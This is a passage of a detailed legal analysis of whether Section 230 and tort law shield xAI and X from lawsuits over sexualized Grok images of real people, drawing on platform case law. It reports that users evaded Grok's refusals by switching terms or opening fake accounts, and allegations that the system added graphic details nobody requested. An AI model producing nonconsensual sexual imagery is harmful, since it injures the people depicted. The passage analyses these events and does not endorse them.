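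The usual test comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), another Ninth Circuit case. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend put nude photographs of her in fake Yahoo profiles, and strangers began to turn up at her office. She asked Yahoo to remove the profiles. A Yahoo director eventually phoned and promised to deal with them, but about two months later they were still up, and Barnes sued. The judges held that Section 230 bars a claim if all of these are true:

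1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information at issue came from someone else.

To decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, a court looks at the duty the company allegedly broke, whatever the plaintiff calls the claim. Publishers review and edit material and decide whether to publish or withdraw it. Barnes's negligence claim against Yahoo failed because she alleged that it did a bad job of removing profiles, which is a publisher's work. But she could sue over Yahoo's broken promise to remove them, because that duty came from the promise itself.

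Iorio and McBrien (2024), in *EPIC Traces the Ninth Circuit's Surprisingly Narrow Section 230 Interpretation*, describe how the court's rulings developed over the next 15 years. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which often supports people suing platforms.

### A feature that is dangerous whatever users post

In 2017, a car carrying three young men ran off a Wisconsin road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree, killing all three. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that its maker, Snap, knew this.

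The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the filter helped users make posts, as Goldman (2021) recounts in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Wardlaw (2021) wrote in *Lemmon v. Snap* that the parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer, which has a duty to design a reasonably safe product whether or not it publishes anything. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without altering or removing any posts. The parents were also relying on the filter and the app's reward system, both of which Snap had built itself.

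The ruling has a limit that could help xAI. The danger arose while the young men were driving, and would have been the same if nobody had ever seen their video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, stresses that the parents could not have blamed Snap for what other users made with the filter. Most people suing over Grok, however, were harmed because others saw a picture.

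### Promises and general assurances

Yolo was a Snapchat add-on for sending anonymous messages. It told users it would unmask and ban anyone who harassed others. Carson Bride, who was 16, died by suicide in 2020 after receiving anonymous abuse and searching online for a way to find out who was sending it. His family and three other teenagers sued, alleging that Yolo never unmasked or banned anybody.

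Judge Siler (2024), in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc.*, let the misrepresentation claims proceed because, much as in *Barnes*, the family was trying to hold Yolo to its own promises. EPIC welcomed that part of the decision in *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024). Goldman objects in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* that Yolo's statements were never enforceable promises. The company then stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted, so the plaintiffs may have trouble collecting anything.

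In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that the dating app's assurance of a safe and secure environment was too general to count as a promise. The plaintiff, who relied on that assurance in his case, was a 15-year-old boy in Canada when he joined Grindr, an app for gay men, by claiming to be an adult. Over four days the app matched him with four men, who he says raped him.

The governments' lawsuits over Grok fall somewhere in between, because X's ban on nonconsensual nudity is more specific than a claim to be safe but less definite than Yolo's promise to unmask and ban bullies.

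### Missing safeguards

The same families also argued that Yolo's design was defective because anonymous messaging for teenagers was inherently dangerous. The judges rejected this claim because they thought that, however the families described the defect, the harm came from what other users had written, and allowing the claim would make Yolo liable for those messages.

The boy in *Doe v. Grindr* also lost his design claims. He argued that Grindr should not have matched children with adults. The judges said that Grindr could prevent this only by monitoring its users and blocking some of their communications. They also regarded matching as a neutral feature that helped users talk to each other.

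*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) has more in common with the Grok cases. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend made fake Grindr profiles in his name and told men that he wanted rough sex. By Herrick's account, more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace, some after the profiles had told them that his refusals were part of a game. Herrick sued for design defect, alleging that Grindr had no effective way to detect impersonation or keep an abusive user off the app. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, dismissed the claim. It found that the danger came from the former boyfriend's profiles and that Herrick was really complaining about Grindr's failure to remove them. The decision was a summary order, which doesn't bind later panels of the court, though judges still cite it.

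Like many people depicted in generated images, Herrick was not using the app when the profiles harmed him and could not protect himself by staying off it. That did not affect the result, because Section 230 immunity does not depend on whether the plaintiff is a customer.

### The reporting tool

X, formerly Twitter, is the most relevant company in these cases. In *Doe v. Twitter*, someone posing as a teenage girl tricked two 13-year-old boys into sending sexual videos of themselves, which later appeared on Twitter. One boy and his mother complained. Twitter replied that it would take no action, and removed the videos only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened on January 30, 2020, according to PPC Land's *Federal court allows child exploitation case against X to proceed*.

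Judge Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, divided the claims, with these results:

- **Failing to remove the videos:** barred.
- **Search features that allegedly amplified such videos:** barred.
- **Knowingly benefiting from sex trafficking:** barred, despite the 2018 exception.
- **A reporting tool that made it too hard to report child abuse material:** not barred.
- **Failing to report the videos promptly to the national clearinghouse, once Twitter knew of them:** not barred.

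The boys argued that removing the videos would not have required monitoring, because Twitter already knew about them. Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* explains that the judges disagreed. They treated taking down a known post as part of a publisher's job, but not building a usable form or sending a report to the clearinghouse.

This ruling gives plaintiffs a narrow opening. Under it, X would not be liable if it built a perfect reporting form and still declined to remove what people report. The boys will also have to prove that the form made a difference, which is harder because Twitter read one of their complaints and rejected it. *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, published by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which represents the boys, calls the barred claims the most important part of the case. The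 remaining claims are back in the trial court.

### Recommendations

Courts disagree most about algorithms that choose what each user sees. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that had recommended a drug-related group to a man and notified him of a reply. He bought fentanyl-laced heroin there and died. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Snap Decision Limits Section 230 Immunity* explains that his mother called the recommendations the website's own content, but the judges saw them as neutral tools for helping users communicate.

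In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit (2024) sided with the mother of Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old who died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had shown her such a video on her For You page, its personalized feed. Weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had observed that platforms engage in their own protected expression when they curate other people's posts. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The judges suggested that the answer might have differed if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. One judge would have cut back Section 230's protection more generally, TeachPrivacy reports.

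*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) sharply criticizes the Third Circuit's decision, but EFF gives a clearer reason to think it wrong. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter makes an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects, but at common law it can still be liable for libel in the letter. Congress passed Section 230 to free online services from that kind of liability. If choosing a post turned it into the platform's own speech, platforms would lose this protection whenever they did what publishers do. The best reply to this strong objection is that Nylah never asked for the video, and TikTok added something its author had not by deciding to put it in front of a child.

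Two courts rejected the Third Circuit's approach in 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, a pastor's daughter sued Facebook's owner over her father's murder in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She alleged that Facebook's ranking system had radicalized the gunman by showing him extreme posts to keep him engaged. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case because it considered arranging and ranking other people's posts to be ordinary editorial work, even when software does it.

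The other case arose from the 2022 shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, where a gunman killed ten Black people. Families sued ten services, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Reddit, alleging that the products had addicted the gunman and shown him racist material. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claims. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, an intermediate New York appeals court, reversed by three votes to two. Goldman notes in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the majority relied on the First Amendment as well as Section 230. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommendations were publishing, and that the First Amendment did if they were the companies' own speech. The dissenting judges thought the families had a valid claim about addictive design.

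That reasoning would leave plaintiffs like Nylah's mother with nothing, even if the Third Circuit is right about Section 230. New York's highest court has taken up the case. The Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, filed a brief there on July 31, according to its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). No decision is known.

### Would the company have to monitor what users post?

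In a 2024 case about scam advertisements on Facebook, the Ninth Circuit framed the test so that judges can apply it fairly easily. They ask where the legal duty behind the claim comes from and what it would require the company to do. Section 230 blocks the claim if the duty comes from the company's role as a publisher or would require the company to monitor other people's posts.

The last column of the table applies a simple version of the monitoring question to each case.

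| Case | What the plaintiff attacked | Did the claim survive Section 230? | Could the company fix it without judging individual posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lemmon v. Snap* | Speed Filter and rewards | Yes | Yes, by removing the filter |
| *Bride v. Yolo* | Broken promise to unmask bullies | Yes | No |
| *Bride v. Yolo* | Anonymous messages | No | Yes, by ending anonymity |
| *Doe v. Twitter* | Reporting tool | Yes | Yes, with a better form |
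| *Doe v. Twitter* | Failure to remove videos | No | No |
| *Herrick v. Grindr* | No effective way to stop impersonators | No | Probably not |
| *Doe v. Grindr* | Matching a child with adults | No | Partly, by checking ages at sign-up |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | Recommending a dangerous video | Yes | Only by giving up such recommendations |
| *M.P. v. Meta*, *Patterson v. Meta* | Ranking posts to hold attention | No | Only by giving up such ranking |

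The question explains *Lemmon* and most of *Doe v. Twitter*. It explains *Yolo* less well, since the app could have ended anonymity without reading a message. The judges in *Yolo* gave more weight to the harm having come through other users' words. But in 2019 the same court said that Section 230 doesn't apply merely because a user's post is one of the causes of a harm. Those positions are hard to reconcile, and a plaintiff with a claim about posting would cite the 2019 case while a platform would cite *Yolo*.

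One question courts ask is whether a duty would require the platform to monitor users' posts. A duty to show requesters each picture before it goes public clearly would not, but a duty to delete sexualized pictures would, unless the platform counts as the source of those pictures.

Courts have also reached opposite results about the same features. In her November 2023 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court let the state sue over Instagram's addictive design. The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from how the platform works and not from the content on it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The trial judge had found that nothing in the case would require Meta to edit,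 remove or monitor posts. Meta answered, in a brief quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case*, that without users' content "no one would use it". That is true, but the platform's design could still be defective, just as a phone that nobody would use without calls can have a defective battery.

Texas courts matter because X's terms require users to sue there. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected a claim that MySpace should have checked ages to protect a girl who joined at 13 and was assaulted at 14 by a man she met through the site. The Texas Supreme Court barred similar product and negligence claims against Facebook in 2021, though it allowed claims under a state trafficking law. More recently, the Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law that required platforms to monitor and filter content. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for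 Social Media Platforms in Texas*, approves of that decision but worries about Judge James Ho's dissent, which would have weakened Section 230. A judge in Texas would be less likely than one in Boston to accept a design claim that depends on users' posts.

### The 2026 trials

Two juries found against social media companies in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than the videos themselves. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the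 trial.

Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June, and both companies appealed in July. Whether Section 230 applies is largely a question of law, so the appeals court's ruling will clarify it more than the jury's verdict did.

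New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children. A jury returned a $375 million verdict after finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health. In August a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The money will fund state programs, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (Moon, 2026). A separate New Mexico case over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data led to a $25 billion order against Meta in October.

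The New Mexico verdict is the better guide to the state lawsuits against xAI and X, because it rested on what the company had concealed. As in *Yolo*, a state can make that kind of claim without blaming a company for any particular post.

### Appeals and the Supreme Court

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 bars claims that Meta failed to warn people about addiction. Meta had appealed Judge Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss those claims, but Judge Nguyen (2026) wrote that the court had no power to hear the appeal yet. Section 230 gives companies a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, as Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) explains, so they normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal. The ruling affects about 2,400 lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching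 Section 230* (2026). It also cleared the way for a trial in Oakland, where 29 state attorneys general accused Meta of hooking young users and misleading consumers.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled that platforms generally cannot appeal the rejection of a Section 230 defense before trial. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), EFF lawyer Cope fears that platforms will now face long and expensive lawsuits that Section 230 should have ended early. Small services have the most to lose, since Meta can afford a trial. In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), EPIC welcomes the decision. Massachusetts's highest court took the opposite view in April and let Meta appeal before trial. If the San José judge rejects a Section 230 defense by xAI, the company would ordinarily have to hand over its records and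 go to trial before an appeals court considered the defense, which would make settling more attractive.

No 2026 US Supreme Court ruling is known to have changed how Section 230 applies to design claims. The Court avoided the subject in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations and later declined to hear *Doe v. Twitter*. In May it turned away Meta's appeal in a Vermont addiction case, but that dispute was over whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction over the company, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*.

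Two petitions could give the justices a better opportunity. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks them to review Nevada's case against the company, which the state's highest court let continue. Meta filed a second petition two weeks later, over the Massachusetts ruling, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). The Court is not known to have acted on either. If it refuses both, the state rulings will stand, but that would not mean the justices agree with them.

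## Does that immunity cover an image made by the platform's own model?

Section 230 protects an online service only from claims over information "provided by another information content provider". In the cases against Grindr and Yolo, a user had written the message or set up the fake profile. To get the same protection for an image made by its Grok model, xAI would have to argue that the requester provided the image, even though the requester only typed a few words.

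In January, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) described it as far from certain that Grok would make American courts decide whether a model creates content or merely hosts it. Eleven months later, no court is known to have ruled on that question for a Grok image. Judges have begun to rule on other companies' AI tools, and the most closely related decision went against immunity.

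### The material-contribution test

Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider, so one picture can have two providers, and a company that is one of them can't treat the picture as entirely someone else's. But almost any service helps its users "develop" content in some sense, if only by giving them a box to type in. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit narrowed the word, holding that a service loses immunity only if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the conduct.

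The judges gave the example of a user who writes that a named person did not steal some artwork. A site that corrects the spelling keeps its immunity, but one that deletes the word "not" turns the sentence into a libel and becomes responsible for it. Grok's edits look a lot like the deletion, because the photograph the woman posted was innocent and everything wrong with the new picture comes from the alteration. The comparison isn't perfect, since a user told Grok to change the clothes, whereas nobody told the site in the example to delete the word.

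Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, explains that the site kept its immunity for its open comment box because the box was generic and did not encourage anything unlawful. Users who tag @grok can likewise type whatever they like, so Section 230 should protect X for hosting the words "remove her clothes".

The resulting image is separate information. Villanueva cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit required separate analysis of each claim and each piece of information. The company allegedly introduced errors when processing public records, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over those errors. Villanueva was writing about Grok's fact-checks, but the reasoning applies at least as well to images, because an edited photograph departs further from its source than a garbled record does.

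### Did the requester or the model make the picture?

One argument for immunity is that the requester made the harmful choices by picking the woman, finding her photograph and deciding what to do to it. The model would also have made a harmless edit, such as adding a hat, if asked. xAI's best precedent is probably *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), in which someone set up a fake dating profile of an actress by choosing answers, some of them sexually suggestive, from menus that the site had written. The Ninth Circuit held that the site was immune because the user had chosen the answers.

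Several lawyers lean toward yes. Those at the law firm Crowell & Moring argue that the protection extends to generative AI platforms. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible, and that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Baldocchi assumes the statute protects platforms offering generative AI, but cites only the statute and a news article.

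Section 230's two authors think it does not cover content that AI generates. Senator Ron Wyden said in January that chatbots "are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate", according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that former Representative Chris Cox agrees. Their opinions carry limited weight in court, because judges interpret the words Congress enacted, not what the drafters say decades later. Wyden and Cox (2023) published a joint article under a headline describing AI as "uncharted territory".

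The statute protects makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds like a description of many AI tools. But during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting what others have written (GZERO Media). His remark was not part of any ruling.

A developer could also argue that a model only recombines other people's material from its training data. In the Daily Journal, Krista Baughman quotes law professor Eugene Volokh's answer that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and they are still liable for libel. Baughman adds that the argument should fail if the false information did not exist in any form until the chatbot published it. That reasoning fits an edited photograph, since pictures of the woman and of bikinis already existed, but none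 showed her wearing that bikini.

### Is Grok like a photo editor?

Image generators are usually compared to photo-editing software. If someone uses an ordinary program to paste a woman's face onto a nude body, hardly anyone would hold the software company responsible. The user has to find the body, cut out the face and match the skin tones, and the program only carries out each step.

A Grok user might type a single word, such as "bikini", and the model supplies the fabric, the pose, the light on the woman's skin and the shape of the body her clothes had covered. Those details make the picture look real, and much of the harm depends on that. The model's role resembles that of a commercial artist who paints to order. A customer who commissions a fake nude is responsible for it, and so is the artist. The words "in whole or in part" in Section 230 allow both the user and the platform to be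 responsible for an image.

The photo editor is still a fair comparison for some requests, such as cropping or brightening a picture, which add nothing of xAI's own. If a user attaches a picture of a costume and asks Grok to put it on someone, more of the result comes from the user. Ordinary editing programs now also have generative features, so a court would have to look at what a feature does, whatever the product is called.

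xAI's share is largest when Grok adds something that nobody requested. In its own tests last year, Gizmodo found that "spicy" mode sometimes made fully nude videos of women but only showed men dancing shirtless. The user had pressed the same button in each case, so the difference came from the system xAI built. A court would struggle to call that a neutral tool.

Jess Asato, the British lawmaker whom users depicted being drugged, says xAI has admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). This is her summary of the company's defense. If it is accurate, xAI added sexual content to the requests as well as generating the images, and American plaintiffs will want records of the rewritten requests.

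### Rulings on AI-made content

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from the federal trial court for Northern California, where the San José cases are also pending. Investors lost money after scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram drew them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to go with an advertiser's message.

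On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 to ad wording produced by Meta's AI tool. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that it was "still the creation of Meta". This reasoning counters xAI's main argument almost directly, because a person requesting an image also supplies the inspiration. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) suggests the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 may protect a model's output when it repeats existing material word for word, but not when it is new.

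Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, call the decision unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. They point out that the judge could have found a material contribution without treating the advertisements as Meta's own. The distinction also matters for Grok, because the creator of a defamatory picture is directly responsible for it, while someone who contributes to another person's wrong is usually an accomplice. The plaintiff may then have to prove that the accomplice knew about the wrong.

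On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs had complained that Meta's algorithms spread the scam advertisements, and he held that the scammers alone had made the unlawful content. His two rulings therefore distinguish making content from spreading it.

*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. It was a ruling on a motion to dismiss and doesn't bind other judges. Meta's tool also allegedly added claims of its own, while many people who asked Grok for images got roughly what they requested. The investors still lost in June, when Judge Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had written false statements that led people to buy shares, their suit was a securities case that federal law did not let them bring under state law. Another judge in the district dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

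Goldman uses the name "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" for this pattern, in which the argument that defeats immunity ruins the rest of the case. Roommates.com also won in the end, when the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing law did not cover people's choice of roommates. No securities law blocks the claims against xAI, but the plaintiffs face a milder version of the problem. The more firmly they argue that xAI itself created a picture, the easier it is for xAI to claim the picture as its own expression and invoke the First Amendment.

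An earlier decision by Judge Pitts, who now has the San José case over images posted on X, may matter more there. In 2024 he let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sue Meta over scam advertisements that used Forrest's likeness. Judge Seeborg read that decision to mean that changing how an advertisement looked to attract more attention was enough of a contribution to lose immunity, and Grok's changes went much further.

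Other rulings help show where the immunity ends. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge in the same district held that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, as Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out. That AI evaluated users' content but created none. Another court treated LiveRamp, which sells access to personal data, as a provider of the dossiers it had helped compile (Goldman 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*).

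Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 in AI cases, at least at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Some AI companies have not relied on it, including Character Technologies in *Garcia* and OpenAI in a Georgia defamation case over ChatGPT that it won in 2025.

### From making a picture to hosting copies of it

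A system that both generates and posts an image takes several steps for each request, and immunity may cover some steps but not others. No court has analyzed Grok's steps separately, so the last column is a forecast.

| Act | Where the content came from | Would Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| **Generating the picture** | The requester's words and xAI's model | Probably not |
| **Posting it from @grok** | The requester's words and xAI's model | Probably not |
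| **Hosting or recommending Grok's post** | From X Corp.'s point of view, perhaps xAI | Unsettled for X Corp. |
| **Hosting a Grok picture that a user uploads** | A user uploaded it, but xAI's model made it | Probably, for X Corp. |
| **Hosting a picture made elsewhere** | A user | Usually yes |

Plaintiffs whose pictures Grok never posted have a second argument against immunity. A claim that xAI should not have made a picture for one private customer arguably doesn't treat the company as a publisher. This would help the San José plaintiff whose images never appeared on X, as well as the Tennessee teenagers. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the teenagers' case as a possible test of the immunity statute. The teenagers probably can't rely on the statute's exception for federal criminal law, since courts have mostly limited it to prosecutions.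 Their claims under Masha's Law may therefore also depend on showing that xAI helped make the pictures.

Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article to online discussion groups. xAI could argue that Grok's account likewise just passed on the requester's content. That argument works only if the picture counts as the requester's content, so the posting adds little to the dispute over generation.

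Even if a court accepted xAI's argument, a claim about the missing posting step might survive, since adding that step wouldn't require xAI to monitor content. A claim about weak filters probably wouldn't survive.

X Corp. could claim immunity for hosting and recommending Grok's posts by arguing that xAI, a separate company, is the "other" provider. That would be a good argument for a platform that had licensed an outside model and played no part in what it produced. It is weaker for X Corp., which Baltimore's lawyers accuse of promoting Grok to its users and supplying the infrastructure. They would say that X Corp. therefore helped to develop the pictures. The San José plaintiffs avoided this dispute by suing only xAI.

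The courts' disagreement over recommendation algorithms matters only if the recommended picture counts as someone else's content. If it does, a plaintiff would have to overcome *Suddeth*, perhaps by citing a New York trial judge's decision in *Nazario*, a case against Meta and TikTok. According to Reason, the judge thought it plausible that the companies had gone beyond "neutral assistance" by identifying the users whom content would affect most.

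X's position is strongest when it hosts users' uploads, as the February 2026 ruling in *Doe v. X Corp.* shows. The plaintiff sold sexually explicit videos on OnlyFans, a subscription site, and had appeared in studio pornography. A third party copied some of this material and uploaded it to X without his consent. He sued under a federal statute that lets people recover $150,000 when someone discloses their intimate images, and alleged that X had also passed the material to xAI.

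Chief Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, ruled against the plaintiff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (But No XX)* reproduces the main part of the order. The judge relied mostly on the statute's exclusion for commercial pornography, which he held still applied when a subscriber copied the material in violation of a site's rules. He added that Section 230 also barred the claims because someone else had provided the content. He rejected the plaintiff's argument that Section 230's exception for intellectual property applied, because the plaintiff was suing under a statute that protects privacy.

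The companies in that case had not made the content themselves, so the ruling is of little help in deciding whether xAI is immune for Grok's own pictures. xAI's lawyers may still cite it, since X's terms send its users' claims to the same federal district. A judge there who accepted that a Grok picture was the requester's content would have a recent local ruling to follow.

Copies of Grok's pictures are harder to classify. When another user saves one and uploads it again, X Corp. is hosting a user's post, much as it did in *Doe*. In written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a witness who opposed immunity for AI output accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts AI images its users post. But xAI's model made the picture, and a plaintiff could sue xAI over the picture's foreseeable spread without suing X Corp. for failing to remove the copy.

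### The user's content or the company's speech

xAI is not known to have asked a court to dismiss a claim over Grok's images under Section 230. Its statements elsewhere suggest how it would argue. On January 3 Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", which treats a request as an upload. In a July lawsuit against a user, xAI accused him of having "abused the tool" (The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user*). Against Asato, it argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". She is suing under English privacy and data-protection law, so Section 230 doesn't apply, but the reasoning is similar. It also concerns only what users typed, and her complaint is about what Grok produced.

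xAI has taken a more awkward position in Minnesota, where it sued in July to block a state ban on nudification tools. TechSpot reports that xAI called the law a content-based ban on free speech. But in the same lawsuit, according to a brief by the Minnesota Attorney General, xAI described Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create".

The two statements are consistent if the speech belongs to the users, but then xAI would be defending other people's rights. The state's lawyers say xAI can't do that, because it claims to prohibit those same users from making nudified images and to ban them when they do. xAI would avoid that objection by calling the images its own speech, but it would then lose its Section 230 defense. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4 because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment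 question open (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)).

The state has a similar problem, because its lawyers made an argument that xAI could repeat almost word for word when a depicted person sues. To show that the state is regulating a product and not speech, they wrote that facilitating users' content "is all that Grok Imagine does". They supported this with a quotation about neutral tools from *Dyroff*, a decision that gave a website immunity under Section 230.

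Plaintiffs can avoid the contradiction more easily than xAI can. Section 230 immunity depends on who is responsible for creating information, while the First Amendment protects expression. A company whose machine makes a picture at a customer's request can be partly responsible for creating it without expressing anything. On that view, the user supplied the idea and xAI made the picture, so xAI has neither immunity nor a free-speech claim of its own. xAI could still argue that a large damages award would restrict what its users can say, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*.

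## Does the user's wrongdoing relieve the companies?

Even if xAI lost the Section 230 argument, it could still blame the users who requested the images. In tort law, a third party's wrongdoing can relieve a company of all liability, but usually only if the company had little reason to expect it. Otherwise, the company and the wrongdoer normally share responsibility. How much the victim can then collect depends heavily on the state and on whether the wrongdoer has any money.

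### The circumvention defense

The companies made their main factual argument on November 23, the day Oregon and Virginia sued. In a statement Silverman quotes, a spokesperson blamed people who were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

A user who breaks the terms of service is in the wrong, but the breach doesn't show how careful xAI was. A claim that the user circumvented safeguards helps xAI more, because it implies that reasonable safeguards existed and that only a determined person got past them.

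The strength of a defense based on the user's wrongdoing depends on what the requester did. Someone who tags @grok, types "remove her clothes" and gets the picture hasn't circumvented anything. Users who switched to substitute terms after a refusal did more to get around the safeguards, and a man who opened new accounts under false names to keep trying did more still. The defense is weakest for the public replies of early January, which account for most of the pictures counted so far.

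Plaintiffs can also use the company's statement that it keeps testing and adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics, because the company will then have trouble arguing that it did not expect abuse.

### What counts as a cause

A plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without it. The Tennessee teenagers' lawyers argue that a generated picture "could not have existed but for the model", and that users control no step of the process after typing the prompt. That is true, but it does little to establish causation in a design case, where the comparison is with a safer version of the same product. In *Soule*, the Camaro case, General Motors argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles even if the wheel bracket had held. California's Supreme Court agreed that this, if proved, would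 defeat the claim.

xAI's version would be that the requester would have used another tool. Some surely would have, but a nudifier app would not have put the picture beneath the woman's own photograph.

The plaintiff also has to show proximate cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. A speeding driver is liable to the pedestrian he hits. But if a tree falls on his car, he isn't liable to his passenger merely because they would have been somewhere else at a legal speed.

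A superseding cause is a later act that breaks the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, and a deliberate crime is the usual example. But under the second Restatement, a crime doesn't break the link if the likelihood of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks, because locks exist to keep intruders out. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit "this type of act". So xAI could be liable even if it didn't foresee the particular man or photograph.

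Courts have applied the rule to conduct a long way from broken locks:

- In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road and killed him.
- In 1983 New York's highest court held a city liable after young workers stole chemicals from a poorly secured school and an eight-year-old found them and burned himself.
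- In 2013 a California appeals court ordered a new trial for a truck driver whose windshield had failed to stop a lump of concrete that a teenager threw from an overpass. The trial judge had wrongly made the manufacturer's liability depend on whether the crime was foreseeable. Objects hit windshields for many reasons, and the question was whether the windshield was safe enough.

The radio case is the closest to Grok because the station had encouraged the race, and Musk had promoted image editing on X and joined the bikini trend. But the teenage drivers were careless, while many people using Grok meant to humiliate someone, and the picture Musk shared was of himself.

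xAI could cite the 2002 school-shooting case, in which the judges thought that makers of games and films could not have foreseen one boy's murders. Very few people who play violent games kill their classmates, but the Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day at the peak.

### Foreseeability changed from week to week

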